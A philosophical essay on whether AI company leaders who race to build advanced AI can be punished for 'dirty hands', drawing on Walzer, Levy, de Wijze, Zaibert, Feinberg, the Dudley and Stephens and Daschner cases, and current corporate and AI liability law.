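Suppose an AI leader sincerely and correctly claims that racing was necessary. It was the best choice open to him, but it still wronged the people he put at risk. Walzer would both honour and punish him. Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels, philosophers who accept that leaders can have dirty hands, think punishing him would be unjust. Their case is strong, partly because Walzer never said why the leader deserves to suffer for doing what he should have done.

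### What Walzer borrowed

Walzer declined to defend any particular theory of punishment. In *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'* (2013), the political theorist Stephen de Wijze found that Walzer's essay draws on three rival theories without choosing between them. Each theory has trouble justifying punishment for an act that was also right.

Retributivists think wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it, in proportion to the wrong they did, even if no good comes of it. Walzer's talk of a determinate penalty for a determinate crime is retributivist. But the leader with dirty hands did what he ought to have done, and for moral reasons. De Wijze thinks punishing him for that is very close to punishing the innocent.

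Consequentialists justify punishment by its effects, such as deterring or reforming offenders. Walzer sounds like one of them when he hopes that a penalty will make leaders hesitate. But if the same emergency arose again, we would want the leader to do the same thing, so there is nothing to deter or reform. Levy adds that anyone who justifies punishment by its effects must judge everything else that way, which would mean that the leader's act was simply right and his hands were never dirty. This goes too far, because a person can think that speeding fines exist only to prevent accidents and still think that torture is wrong whatever it prevents.

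Walzer could reply that leaders often misjudge necessity, and that penalizing everyone who pleads it would make the careless ones think harder. That is a sensible reason for a penalty, but it would make a leader who judged correctly suffer so that others might be more careful. Critics have long raised a similar objection to consequentialists, that they would let the state punish an innocent person whenever it was useful.

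On the communicative theory, punishment conveys censure so that the offender will see that the act was unacceptable, repent, and not do it again. Walzer leans this way when he says that the leader's suffering sometimes needs social expression. Levy objects that we are also supposed to honour the leader, and asks "what punishment is also an expression of our honouring attitude?" But mixed messages are common. We can thank a friend for telling a lie that protected us and also tell her that it hurt someone else. It is harder to see why anyone would need to make her suffer to convey both. De Wijze notes that critics raise this objection against communicative theories in general, because words or ceremonies might convey censure equally well.

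### Levy's argument

Levy's most important argument against retribution, in *Punishing the dirty* (2006), starts by separating wrongdoing from blame. Someone who could not have foreseen the result of her act may do wrong without being to blame, and someone who meant harm may be to blame even though, by luck, none came of it. Levy then argues that people are to blame only if they could have avoided blame by acting differently. Walzer's leader could not, because he wrongs the prisoner if he orders the torture and fails the people in the apartment buildings if he refuses. Levy concludes that the leader is blameless, so retributivists cannot justify punishing him.

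The argument is most persuasive in a case that de Wijze himself uses, which Primoratz (2007) describes in *Politics and Morality*. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. Sophie may well feel guilty for the rest of her life, but it would be monstrous for a court to sentence her for choosing.

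Politicians generally have more options than Sophie. Coady points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the British government could have refused to bomb German cities, and had declared before the war that it would not bomb them. Levy can grant this, because his argument requires only that no better option existed. So a leader who relies on Levy's argument has to show that every alternative was at least as bad. If a better course was available, he could have avoided blame by taking it.

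Levy thinks society should confront the wrong and compensate the victims in the name of everyone responsible. In a democracy that means all of us, because we elect politicians knowing they will sometimes do such things on our behalf. De Wijze finds this too vague to replace punishment. He asks how anyone would compensate the tortured rebel in Walzer's example, whether with freedom, a public apology, money or some combination. These are reasonable questions, but they don't show that Levy is wrong about blame.

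Meisels considers a leader innocent if he acted in good faith, with proper caution and at risk to his career and reputation, and she calls punishing him "simply wrong". Her argument does not cover leaders who were careless or risked nothing, even if they say they had no choice.

### A wrong that remains

On Kai Nielsen's view, a leader who chose the lesser evil has no guilt to punish, even if the leader feels guilty. Nielsen calls talk of doing wrong in order to do right "paradox-mongering". He is a weak consequentialist, meaning he thinks morality doesn't forbid or require any kind of act whatever the consequences. As Primoratz explains, he doesn't have to be a utilitarian to believe this, since he can care about many things besides happiness.

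Eggert's defence of dirty hands directly answers this view. She uses the example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. If diverting it is permissible, that is because it saves five lives, which has nothing to do with the one person's right not to be killed. He never gave up that right, so Eggert concludes that he still has it when the trolley hits him, and that whoever diverted the trolley has wronged him and may owe an apology and compensation.

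Some philosophers try to escape this conclusion by defining rights more narrowly, so that nobody ever had a right not to be killed when five other lives depended on it. Eggert replies that rights ought to help us reach decisions, but rights defined this way would only record decisions we had already reached on other grounds. This seems correct, and gives us good reason to reject Nielsen's view. We don't normally think that a person's claim against us disappears as soon as somebody else's need is greater.

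But Eggert does not try to answer Levy. She describes the person with dirty hands as being in this position "through no fault of her own", and in a footnote that cites Levy, she declines to say whether such a person is to blame. She defends duties to make amends, which a person can owe without being condemned. If she is right, people whom an AI company endangers for good reasons may have a claim on it for an apology or reparation, but it does not follow that its chief executive deserves to suffer.

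### De Wijze's three replies

De Wijze agrees with Levy that the standard theories fail. But he thinks Levy wrongly assumed that no others were possible, and he offers three justifications of his own, each of which he considers sufficient.

One of de Wijze's justifications for punishing leaders with dirty hands is catharsis. Punishment lets them acknowledge the wrong, atone for it and return to the community in good standing. He adapts this from Stephen Garvey's theory of punishment as atonement, in which an offender repents, apologises, makes reparation and does penance, and the victim then forgives. Because politicians act in a public role, de Wijze wants the authorities to punish them publicly, so that the public can forgive them.

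Catharsis explains well why a decent leader might ask for punishment, and why that punishment should end. It is a much less convincing reason to punish someone who does not want it. De Wijze compares the process to therapy, and we do not normally force therapy on competent adults for their own good. A leader who sees nothing to atone for will get no relief from punishment, and Amodei may be such a leader, since he thinks Anthropic's record validates its strategy. Catharsis also depends on a victim who is willing to forgive, and a man tortured by the state doesn't owe it forgiveness, however sincerely the leader repents.

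De Wijze takes another justification from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that the evil of an act extends beyond the deed and the doer to the victim. By accepting punishment, a leader shows that he understands what he did to another human being, even if that person meant harm. De Wijze thinks politicians especially need this, since they easily persuade themselves that the wrong did not count because it was unavoidable, or that the victims matter less because they brought it on themselves.

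Of the three, this one is the most relevant to AI leaders. People who talk about saving billions of lives may well stop noticing the people they have put in danger, and a penalty would make those people harder to ignore. But the objection to communicative theories applies here as well, because a leader can recognise a victim without being punished, by apologising to him, paying him or naming him in public. De Wijze asks Levy how compensation could acknowledge the tortured rebel. We could equally ask de Wijze how seeing the leader in prison would help the rebel. Some victims do want that, but others only want somebody to admit what happened.

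De Wijze's remaining justification is causal responsibility. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child. We expect the driver to feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel. De Wijze also cites Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, then blinded himself and went into exile. He concludes that we can be answerable for a terrible event merely because we caused it, and that we may owe something for it even if we could not have done otherwise.

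The examples count against his view. Most people would think less of the lorry driver if he felt nothing, but they would be appalled if a court punished him for an accident he could not have prevented. Oedipus punished himself. Both cases support penance, or at least a feeling that one ought to make up for what happened, but neither shows that other people may impose a punishment. If causing harm were enough to justify punishment, we could punish a very large number of blameless people, including many engineers who have worked on AI systems.

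De Wijze also seems to have changed his position. In 2013 he allowed that blame might be inappropriate for someone with dirty hands and argued that punishment was needed anyway. In *Punishing “Dirty Hands”* (2018), an essay on Zaibert's book *Rethinking Punishment*, he says instead that anyone responsible in these cases is also blameworthy. The later claim directly contradicts Levy and, if true, would justify punishment. But he supports it only by repeating that a terrible act leaves something behind even when the agent resisted it, which Levy could accept.

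### Punishing the punishers

Zaibert questions the assumption, shared by both sides, that a justified punishment involves no moral loss. He thinks every punishment involves a conflict between giving wrongdoers the suffering they deserve and showing them mercy, and that something of value is lost either way. His example is Captain Vere in Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, who hangs a young sailor for accidentally killing the man who had falsely accused him. De Wijze reads Vere's decision as justified, all things considered, but also as a grave injustice that troubled Vere until he died.

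If Zaibert is right, punishing anyone is partly wrong, so showing that it would be partly wrong to punish a leader with dirty hands is not enough to rule it out. This weakens Meisels's charge somewhat but barely affects Levy's. Zaibert's conflict arises when someone deserves to suffer and we must decide whether to spare him. Levy argues that a leader with dirty hands does not deserve to suffer, so there is nothing to weigh against mercy.

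Zaibert's view also makes an old difficulty worse. Walzer added that when we dirty our own hands by punishing the leader, we must find a way to answer for that too. Coady reasons that because the leader acted rightly, he in some sense does not deserve punishment, so those who punish him commit a necessary wrong of their own. They should then be punished in turn, which is another necessary wrong, and so on without end. De Wijze worries that this would leave every citizen of a democracy permanently guilty, so the idea of dirty hands would no longer distinguish anyone. He suggests that only punishments above some threshold of seriousness dirty the punisher, but he admits that the problem remains unsolved. Zaibert calls the regress formidable and leaves it for another occasion.

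The regress may be less serious than it looks. A judge who sends a torturer to prison has done nothing nearly as bad as torture, even if she has some regrets about it. Any punishment she deserves must therefore be smaller, and whoever punished her would deserve less still, so the punishments would soon be too small to matter. The regress is worrying mainly when the penalty is terrible. Camus's assassins are hanged, and anyone who hanged a leader for doing the right thing would be guilty of a serious wrong.

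This gives us a reason to prefer mild penalties whenever we are unsure that the leader deserves any. But the fifth condition drawn from Walzer's essay requires a penalty heavy enough to make a leader hesitate. We can meet both demands only if some burdens are heavy for a leader without seriously wronging him. Taking away something he had no right to keep might be one such burden.

### Who authorised the race?

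Levy's argument holds only if the leader had no better alternative and citizens authorised what he did. Both conditions are easier to accept about an elected politician than about the founder of an AI company.

Coady doubts the claim about citizens even in politics. Hiring a debt collector does not authorise him to torture the debtor, even when nothing else will get the money back, and Coady sees no reason why electing a politician should authorise more. In his view, citizens who think the leader should break a deep moral rule on their behalf share the guilt, but those who object do not, and neither do those who think the act was right and involved no wrong.

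An AI executive has no voters to share his guilt, although the directors, investors and employees who backed him may well share responsibility. Politicians and commentators who urge American companies to win the AI race also share some of it, by Coady's reasoning, but the rest of the public does not. Levy also extends responsibility to those who benefit from a dirty act. Many people use AI systems, but using a chatbot to improve a letter does not amount to asking anyone to endanger the world.

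Coady's other complaint about punishment is that if all citizens share a leader's guilt, it is "massively hypocritical" for them to shame him while they enjoy the results. This charge has little force against people whom nobody consulted, since they could condemn an AI executive without condemning themselves.

But an executive is not guilty merely because nobody elected them. Zaibert rejects Walzer's suggestion that ordinary people have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. He argues that a private person who refuses to get involved sometimes deserves as much criticism as a politician who refuses. He discusses Chaim Rumkowski, whom the Nazis put in charge of the Jewish population of the Lodz ghetto. Rumkowski ruled it harshly and organised deportations, believing that he was preventing something worse, and historians have called him both a collaborator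 and a hero. Zaibert does not judge him. Nobody had elected Rumkowski either, and it would be absurd to count that as a separate offence. He was a prisoner and did not create the situation he was in, which counts in his favour.

### A necessity of one's own making

The most promising reply to Levy is that a founder chose to enter the race. Garrett Cullity, another contributor to Primoratz's collection, distinguishes two ways in which a person's best available act might break a moral rule. As Primoratz summarises him, if the person is in that situation through no fault of his own, he can justify his act to the people it harms, and he should feel regret but not remorse, because he hasn't wronged them. Eggert would disagree, since she thinks that the victim's right survives. But if the person is there because of something he should not have done, he can show only that he made the best of a bad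 position. He cannot justify to his victims the conduct that put him in it, so he has wronged them and ought to feel remorse.

Suppose a builder promises the same week to two families. When the week comes, he should repair the leaking roof and let the other family down, but that family can still blame him for making both promises. Levy's principle does not protect him, since he could have avoided all blame by checking his diary a month earlier. Criminal law often limits the defence of necessity in a similar way when defendants are at fault for creating the situation.

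This would restore blame in some cases, but it gives Walzer less support than it seems to. The family blames the builder for overbooking, an ordinary, unnecessary wrong. If we punish a founder for starting or speeding up a dangerous race, we are likewise punishing him for an earlier, avoidable act. Levy could accept that. Walzer made the stronger claim that the leader deserves punishment for the necessary act itself, and nobody discussed here has defended that claim convincingly.

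The difference matters in practice because a fitting penalty has to be for a specific wrong. Founding an AI company is not obviously wrong, and a founder re-enters the race whenever he raises money to train a much larger model or releases one early enough to make his rivals hurry. Anyone who wants to blame him for creating the necessity he now claims has to say which of these decisions he should not have made, and what he knew when he made it.

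The heads of AI companies are easier to blame than most of their employees, at least as far as knowledge is concerned. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) sets out five conditions that philosophers have proposed for blame: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. It identifies causality and knowledge as the main obstacles to blaming developers, partly because the behaviour of self-learning systems is hard to predict. An engineer who improves one component may have little idea what the finished system will do, but an executive who has publicly warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe can't plead ignorance of the danger. A rival who has said nothing can't plead ignorance either, since he has heard the same warnings and had every chance to look into them, so this argument doesn't single out executives who warn honestly.

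Causality is more difficult. If one company had never existed, others would probably still be racing, so its founder can say that he did not create the necessity. De Wijze holds that dirty hands arise mainly from the immoral acts or projects of other people, but this does not support the founder, because each leader in a race is one of those other people to his rivals. Two men who have agreed to a duel may each have to shoot to survive, but the survivor cannot excuse the killing by saying he had no choice, because he helped create the situation that forced him to shoot.

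The comparison is unfair to an AI leader if he had a better reason to take part than the duellists did. Zaibert argues that we have something like a duty not to put ourselves, without good reason, in situations where we may have to do terrible things. But if we enter such a situation because doing a terrible thing is the only way to prevent a worse one, we may have had something like a duty to enter it, and our willingness may even deserve praise.

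The founder's best answer to the charge is therefore that entering was itself justified. Others were already racing, or were about to, and he joined because he believed he could make the outcome safer. A surgeon who volunteers in a war zone will have to let some patients die to save others, but we don't think that choosing to be there makes the deaths her fault. We should judge the founder's reasons by what he could reasonably believe when he entered. He would be much less to blame if he acted on a well-founded belief that later proved mistaken than if he acted on a convenient one that he never tested.

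But the surgeon does not add to the number of wounded, whereas an AI company that reaches the frontier speeds up the field, as Amodei concedes. The answer succeeds only if the safety the company brought was worth the added speed. The people who moved first will find the answer harder to use, since they cannot say they joined a race to restrain it if there was hardly a race before they came. Meisels's blameless leader also put his career and reputation at risk. A founder who becomes extremely rich by racing may have acted in good faith, but he has not made the kind of sacrifice that helps the rest of us believe it.

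A chief executive who takes over a company that is already racing is more like a politician Coady describes, who inherits an unjust war. She wants to end it, but continues it for a time because an immediate withdrawal would leave innocent people worse off. She is not to blame for the war, and if she really is ending it, she may not be to blame for the delay. Coady adds that a leader's own earlier decisions may have trapped her. A founder who now wants everyone to slow down resembles a politician who started the war herself. If she is right to withdraw gradually, it would be unjust to punish her for that, but she would still have to answer for starting the war.

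## Is a punishment that no authority imposes merely symbolic?

Walzer admits that usually nobody punishes a leader for a necessary wrong, so we mostly have to imagine the penalty he asks for. He thinks "there is rarely a Czarist executioner waiting in the wings" mainly because politicians act in an official capacity. Without an executioner, he adds, only we can uphold the rules, and we probably have no way of doing it "except through philosophic reiteration and political activity".

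### The charge of empty show

An imagined penalty takes nothing from the leader. Suppose he orders the torture and keeps his office and honours, while philosophers agree that he ought to have been punished. The man he had tortured is no better off, and the next leader has no more reason to hesitate. The demand may even help the leader. Walzer counts accepting guilt as evidence of fitness for politics, so an ambitious politician has a reason to declare his guilt publicly. If no penalty follows, he gains a reputation for having a conscience and loses nothing.

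Walzer's partial answer is that imagining a penalty makes us look closely at the crime. Hoerderer's question about whether anyone can govern innocently leaves out "questions of degree", such as whether a ruler was crueller than he needed to be. Anyone who has to name fair penalties for both the torture and the deal over school contracts must consider those questions. This helps the people who judge the leader, but it puts no burden on him, so it is hard to call it punishment.

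Philosophers who write about dirty hands have seldom objected that a punishment is merely symbolic if no authority imposes it. Nick and de Wijze's summary of the debate over punishment includes critics who think it unjust to punish the leader, but none who think it empty. De Wijze, writing alone in 2018, comes closer when he calls Walzer "frustratingly vague" about which theory of punishment could support his view, though he is complaining about a missing explanation. He also credits Walzer with a solution Walzer did not have. He believes Walzer favours the Catholic tradition because it has the state, or some other recognised public authority, set the penalty, but Walzer names no such authority except the priest.

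The suspicion that a leader's guilt can be a pose is clearest in work on American drone strikes. In *Drones and Dirty Hands*, Jones and Parrish describe news stories that portrayed Barack Obama as wrestling with just war theory and then choosing the more aggressive course. Two such stories appeared in 2012, as the White House was turning to his re-election campaign, and they think it easy to see why his image managers would welcome them. By estimates Jones and Parrish consider credible, as many as one in four of the several thousand people killed in the strikes were noncombatants. They also point out that anguish can't be what makes hands dirty, because someone who kills lawfully in self-defence may feel it too.

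Jones and Parrish want to reserve the idea of dirty hands for emergencies that force someone to break a moral rule, and not apply it to policies that break the rule routinely. They quote Walzer's later warning that "we must resist the routinization of emergency". This makes the idea hard to apply to AI executives, whose race has gone on for years. An executive who regrets the race every year but continues it has no completed act to answer for, and his regret becomes part of the routine. Only a single decision within the race could be punished with a penalty that begins and ends.

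### Leaders who stay calm

Someone might answer the charge by saying that the leader at least suffers inwardly, but Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, denies that he has to. Tillyris uses "no pain, no gain" to describe the belief, which he finds among followers of both Weber and Walzer, that good politicians must anguish over their dirty acts and repent of them. He thinks this belief makes decent politics unstable because, if politics regularly calls for dirty acts, people who suffer for each one will eventually either stop noticing or quit. His example of someone who quit is Tim Farron, who resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats in 2017, saying he was torn between living as a faithful Christian and leading a party.

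Tillyris instead proposes a leader who knows the moral wrong in what he does and is calm about it. Walzer suspects that Hoerderer is one of Weber's suffering servants, but Tillyris finds no torment in him. Hoerderer says coolly that he lies when he must, while his young opponent Hugo, who wants to keep the party's principles pure, is willing to shed blood for them. Tillyris also points to Winston Churchill, who called for an "exterminating attack" on Germany by heavy bombers and wrote of the "inward excitement" of balancing terrible things. Following the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, Tillyris argues that an experienced politician needs guilty knowledge but not guilty feelings.

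Tillyris argues that the demand for suffering rests on an assumption that a mind in conflict with itself is malfunctioning. He traces this assumption to Plato, who described the healthy soul as harmonious. Hampshire thought that Plato described the soul this way to support his case against democracy, and that a democrat could just as well describe it as an assembly of competing desires. The political theorist Derek Edyvane adds that the reasoning is circular, because people infer from the pain of inner conflict that something is wrong with them, and that belief may be what makes the conflict painful.

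This is persuasive as psychology, since conscientious people differ and some of them sleep well. But Churchill is a poor example. In a note, Tillyris himself cites Alex Bellamy, who found no sign that Churchill had moral concerns about the bombing when it began. Churchill distanced himself from the policy only once it was strategically unnecessary and he could see that the public opposed it. Observers cannot distinguish a leader who recognizes the moral burden and bears it calmly from one who has never noticed it. Walzer himself objected that the crimes of Weber's hero are limited only by the hero's capacity for suffering, when the limit should be "our capacity for suffering".

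But a leader's distress doesn't prove any more than his calm does. Tillyris objects to a culture of "instant remorse", in which we demand that politicians have the right feelings and display them, and he is right that the display tells us very little. The same is true when an AI executive writes movingly about the risks he is taking. This is not an objection to punishment by other people, who don't need to know how the leader feels, just as a judge can sentence a defendant who seems calm.

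### Condemnation and burden

Calling a punishment symbolic is not in itself a criticism. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that symbolism sets punishment apart from other unpleasant treatment. A parking fine or a football penalty also takes something from people, but it doesn't condemn them. Punishment combines what Feinberg called hard treatment, such as prison, with reprobation, the community's judgment that the person did wrong.

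Feinberg also explained that condemnation can disavow an act. If a pilot fires on another country's aircraft over international waters, his government can disavow the attack by punishing him. If it does nothing, it appears to accept the attack as its own. This account fits Walzer's leader, who acts in our name. Citizens who objected to the torture he ordered can honestly disavow it, but those who wanted it cannot. The account fits the people an AI company endangers even better, since they never authorised anything.

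An imagined penalty does none of this. A government can disavow a pilot's act because it has authority over him, but a philosopher who writes that a leader should have been punished disavows the act only on their own behalf.

But the authority need not be a state. H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, called punishment for breaking non-legal rules a "sub-standard" case, and most theorists have followed him in setting it aside. Zaibert thinks this is a mistake, because people constantly see wrongs in what friends, relatives and strangers do, and make them suffer for it. Someone who learns that her best friend has done something horrible faces the same choice as a court, and may want to teach the friend a lesson, make her think twice next time, or give her what she deserves.

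If Zaibert is right, a leader whom no court will try could still receive real punishment. But his example also shows that informal punishment lacks a court's safeguards. The friend can't ask for a mistrial if we learned of her horrible deed by reading her diary without permission, and no one decides how long we may go on punishing her. Walzer's penalty has to end, and people acting without an institution are bad at stopping. Zaibert is less troubled by this, since he suspects that Walzer's talk of determinate crimes and penalties is too tidy for the messy moral life Walzer describes elsewhere.

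Perhaps condemnation without any burden would be enough. Feinberg took this possibility seriously, imagining a solemn public ritual, with music and drama, that would condemn a criminal without hurting him. In his view, prison expresses condemnation largely by convention, much as black clothes express mourning, so another society might use something gentler. Cristina Roadevin's proposal of "no-fault forgiveness", which Nick and de Wijze describe, is gentler still, expressing disapproval of the leader's act while recognising the good he did. The political theorist Peter Digeser warns that forgiveness could make it too easy for politicians to pass off immoral acts as necessary. He prefers that citizens keep a suspicious distance from their government.

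The British philosopher Antony Duff thinks the burden matters for reasons other than convention. In *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), he describes punishment as secular penance. Because anyone can say sorry, a verbal apology for a serious wrong may not mean much. A burden keeps the offender's attention on what he did and gives his apology some weight. The court imposes this penance whether or not he is sorry, in the hope that he will come to accept it as his own. This comes close to what Walzer seems to want when he moves between punishment and penance. It does not fit Walzer's leader perfectly, because Duff expects a repentant offender to resolve not to repeat the wrong.

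A simpler reason to want a burden is that it makes condemnation more credible. If we condemn a powerful person but go on paying, praising and promoting him as before, he can reasonably conclude that we did not mean it. When the people who condemn him also give up something, such as a useful official or a successful chief executive, he and everyone else have better grounds for believing them.

### Six months for murder

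Leaders with dirty hands do sometimes face an authority that can punish them, like the executioner in Walzer's essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the dirty acts of rulers, such as torture, are often illegal. Courts have had to respond to people who admitted a terrible act, pleaded necessity and had considerable public sympathy.

The most famous English case, R v Dudley and Stephens, began when the yacht Mignonette sank in the South Atlantic in July 1884. Four men escaped in an open boat with two tins of turnips and no fresh water. On the twentieth day the captain, Tom Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was 17 and already very ill. The mate, Edwin Stephens, had agreed to the killing, but the other crewman, Edmund Brooks, had not. All three ate the body, and a passing ship rescued them four days later. Back in England, Dudley openly told officials what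 he had done, apparently because he thought the customs of the sea protected him. Parker's brother shook hands with the three men in court.

The jury found that the men would probably have died without eating Parker and that he would probably have died before them, and left it to the judges to say whether killing him was murder. In December 1884 Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, ruled that it was. "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" he asked. If the defence succeeded, the man who stood to gain from the killing would decide whether it was necessary. Coleridge also said it had been no more necessary to kill the boy than one of the grown men. He conceded that judges often have to set standards they could not reach themselves, but said that compassion for a criminal must not change the definition of the crime and that mercy was a matter for the Crown.

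The court sentenced both men to death, and within days the government commuted the sentence to six months' imprisonment without hard labour. Few people had expected the men to hang, so the death sentence was partly for show, but the rest of the process was real. The court had publicly rejected their plea and given its reasons, and the government reduced the penalty without withdrawing the verdict. The two men went to prison as murderers, even though many people sympathised with them.

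Dudley differs from Walzer's leader in that he was saving himself as well as others, and he chose a victim who could hardly resist. In both respects he is closer to an AI executive than the politician is. Coleridge's question applies directly to the necessity claim, since the people who say they must race also profit from racing. His question about the boy applies too. Companies in the race put at risk people who have no say in it, and it is fair to ask why it is necessary for those people, and not the companies, to bear the danger.

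### A fine that nobody paid

Germany had a case much closer to Walzer's. In September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, kidnapped and killed Jakob von Metzler, the 11-year-old son of a banker, and demanded a ransom of one million euros. The police watched him collect the money and arrested him, but he would not tell them where the boy was. On 1 October Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy head of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain, and to inflict it if the threat failed. Gäfgen revealed the location after about ten minutes, and the police found the boy's body. Daschner recorded his order in a note for the police file.

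Daschner believed the boy might still be alive, and so was mistaken in thinking his act was necessary. Walzer's politician risks the same mistake. Daschner also put his own act on record when he could have hidden it, as Walzer's politician is supposed to do.

In December 2004 the Frankfurt Regional Court convicted Daschner of inciting a subordinate to coercion, and convicted the officer of coercion. It rejected the plea of necessity because the police had not yet exhausted milder methods and Germany's constitution protects human dignity absolutely. In mitigation, it found that the two men had wanted only to save a child, that they were exhausted and under enormous pressure, and that Daschner had openly accepted responsibility. The court gave both men a formal warning and set fines of €10,800 for Daschner and €3,600 for the officer, which they would have to pay only if they offended again.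 Daschner later became head of the police department for technology, logistics and administration.

Gäfgen, by then serving a life sentence for the murder, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2008 a chamber of the court found that Germany had given him sufficient redress by convicting the two men. On 1 June 2010 the Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, overturned that finding by eleven votes to six. It classified the threat as inhuman treatment, though not torture. It accepted that Daschner had wanted to save a life, and that his case differed from those in which officials brutalise a prisoner and cover it up. But it called the fines "almost token" and held that such light, suspended penalties would not deter officials in future emergencies. Daschner's later appointment also made the majority doubt that the German authorities had grasped how serious the matter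 was. They thought officials convicted of ill-treating prisoners should lose their posts.

The minority's position is reasonable. The German court had condemned the act clearly, named the men responsible and given its reasons, and since then no German police officer has been able to claim that the law on such threats is uncertain. This is what Feinberg calls reprobation, with almost no hard treatment. The majority had the better argument about Daschner's case, because after the verdict he had lost no money and held a senior post. Germany had censured him more than it had punished him. In 2011 a Frankfurt court ordered the state of Hesse to pay Gäfgen €3,000 in compensation, but this was reparation and cost Daschner nothing.

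### Asking the public afterwards

Both courts refused to write an exception into the law but relied on discretion to soften the result. The legal scholar Oren Gross makes a similar but more general proposal in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He observes that when governments change the law to cope with an emergency, the new powers tend to outlast it and spread into ordinary life, so he would leave the law unchanged. An official who sincerely believes that only breaking the law can avert disaster may break it, provided that he then tells the public what he did. The public decides afterwards, through prosecutors, juries, legislators or votes, whether to punish him or to ratify the act by a pardon, an indemnity or re-election.

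In 1861, while Congress was away, Abraham Lincoln called up troops and suspended the right of prisoners to challenge their detention in court. He later told Congress that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", in response to public necessity and trusted it to ratify them. Gross's official takes the same risk. He cannot be sure that the public will forgive him, and Gross hopes this uncertainty will make him hesitate.

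Gross's proposal gives Walzer much of what he lacked, since it names an authority and requires the leader to report to it. Critics doubt that this authority, the public, would judge well, because frightened people may approve almost anything, particularly when the victims are foreigners, prisoners or members of an unpopular minority. Much of the German public sided with Daschner, and hardly anyone felt sorry for a man who had murdered a child, so under Gross's model Daschner might have escaped even his conviction. Legal philosophers such as David Dyzenhaus also object that a system that expects officials to step outside the law teaches them to treat it as optional. Gross can reply that officials already do this secretly, but secrecy is a problem for his model too. It has little to offer until an official confesses, and one who expects punishment has good reason to keep quiet. Daschner is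 famous partly because so few people in his position write a note recording what they did.

Gross also lets the public choose between honouring and punishing a leader, whereas Walzer wanted both. If ratifying the act wipes out the wrong, the leader receives only honour. But the model would still allow a public to convict a leader and thank him. The English did something similar with Dudley and Stephens, though they offered sympathy rather than thanks.

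An AI executive could meet the requirement of openness today by announcing that his company was about to release a model that fell short of the standard the company itself recommends, explaining which competitor had forced the decision, and saying what evidence would prove him wrong. It is much less clear who would then rule on his conduct. He has no voters, and his shareholders and customers would be judging an act that benefits them. Whether any court could try him depends on AI law, and there is little of it so far.

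### A penalty or a fee

Openly announcing a fault is not a penalty for it. A light penalty is merely symbolic when it leaves the wrongdoer no worse off than if nobody had objected. Six months is a very short sentence for murder, but Dudley and Stephens served it. Daschner's fine was light, and he never paid it, so the only harm he suffered came from the trial and the verdict.

What happens afterwards can also undo a penalty. Walzer wants the leader honoured, so a medal for saving lives need not cancel a prison term for the torture. Promotion is harder to reconcile with punishment, because people who promptly give a man more power do not seem to seriously condemn how he used it. Daschner's new job at least kept him away from interrogations, so the majority in Strasbourg may have been a little harsh on this point.

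The size of the penalty has to suit the person who pays it. German courts set fines in days of income, and Daschner's was 90 days at €120. A police officer would notice the loss of three months' income. A founder whose shares are worth billions would not notice a fine based on his salary, so his would have to be large in proportion to what racing had earned him. If he keeps nearly all of those gains and continues as before, the fine is a fee for racing, even if a court calls it a punishment.

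## Could the law punish an AI executive personally for racing?

Racing to build AI breaks no general law in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Walzer's comparison with civil disobedience is therefore hard to apply, because it requires the leader to have broken a particular law. Daschner's case fits the comparison, because coercion was already a crime in Germany when he gave his order. A chief executive who went to an American federal court and confessed to racing would have no crime to plead guilty to. The judge must find a factual basis for a guilty plea before entering judgment on it, and a truthful confession to lawful conduct provides none.

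Congress could make racing a crime, but the Constitution forbids punishing people for what they did before the law existed. For conduct so far, an executive could be liable only for some other wrong committed while racing.

### What existing law reaches

Fraud carries the heaviest penalties. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, exposed patients to unreliable tests. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients, and a judge sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison. Prosecutors could similarly charge an AI executive who lied to investors about the safety of his models.

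An executive who is honest about the danger has little to fear from a charge under securities law. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Companies publish such warnings partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. Securities law penalises hiding a danger from people who buy shares, but it gives no remedy to others who face the same danger.

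Negligence law comes closer to addressing what worries people about racing. Someone who carelessly causes foreseeable harm must pay for it, and a company must usually pay for the carelessness of its staff. An executive is personally liable only if he took part in the careless act or directed it. But negligence law does little about the risk itself. Nobody can normally sue until the harm has happened, so the billions of people whom a company may be exposing to a small chance of disaster have no claim unless the disaster happens. If it does, the company may be unable to pay more than a fraction of the loss.

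Shareholders can sue directors and officers who neglect their duties to the company. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, on the ground that the board had made no real effort to monitor food safety. A board that ignored warnings about a dangerous model might face a similar suit. But any money recovered would go to the company, and shareholders have little reason to sue while their company is winning the race.

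Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Members of the public can't enforce this duty, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how the directors struck the balance.

Identified victims have the best claim. Hugging Face, for example, could seek compensation from OpenAI for the July break-in. Under a California law, people who develop, alter or use AI cannot escape liability by asserting that the technology acted autonomously (California Governor's Office, 2025). This helps a victim sue a company but does not make its chief executive personally liable. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who meant to get into someone else's computer, and no OpenAI executive ordered the break-in.

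### What the AI statutes punish

Legislators have begun to write laws specifically for the companies that build the most capable models.

| Law | Who pays | Maximum penalty | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | None | State rules due by 1 January 2028 |
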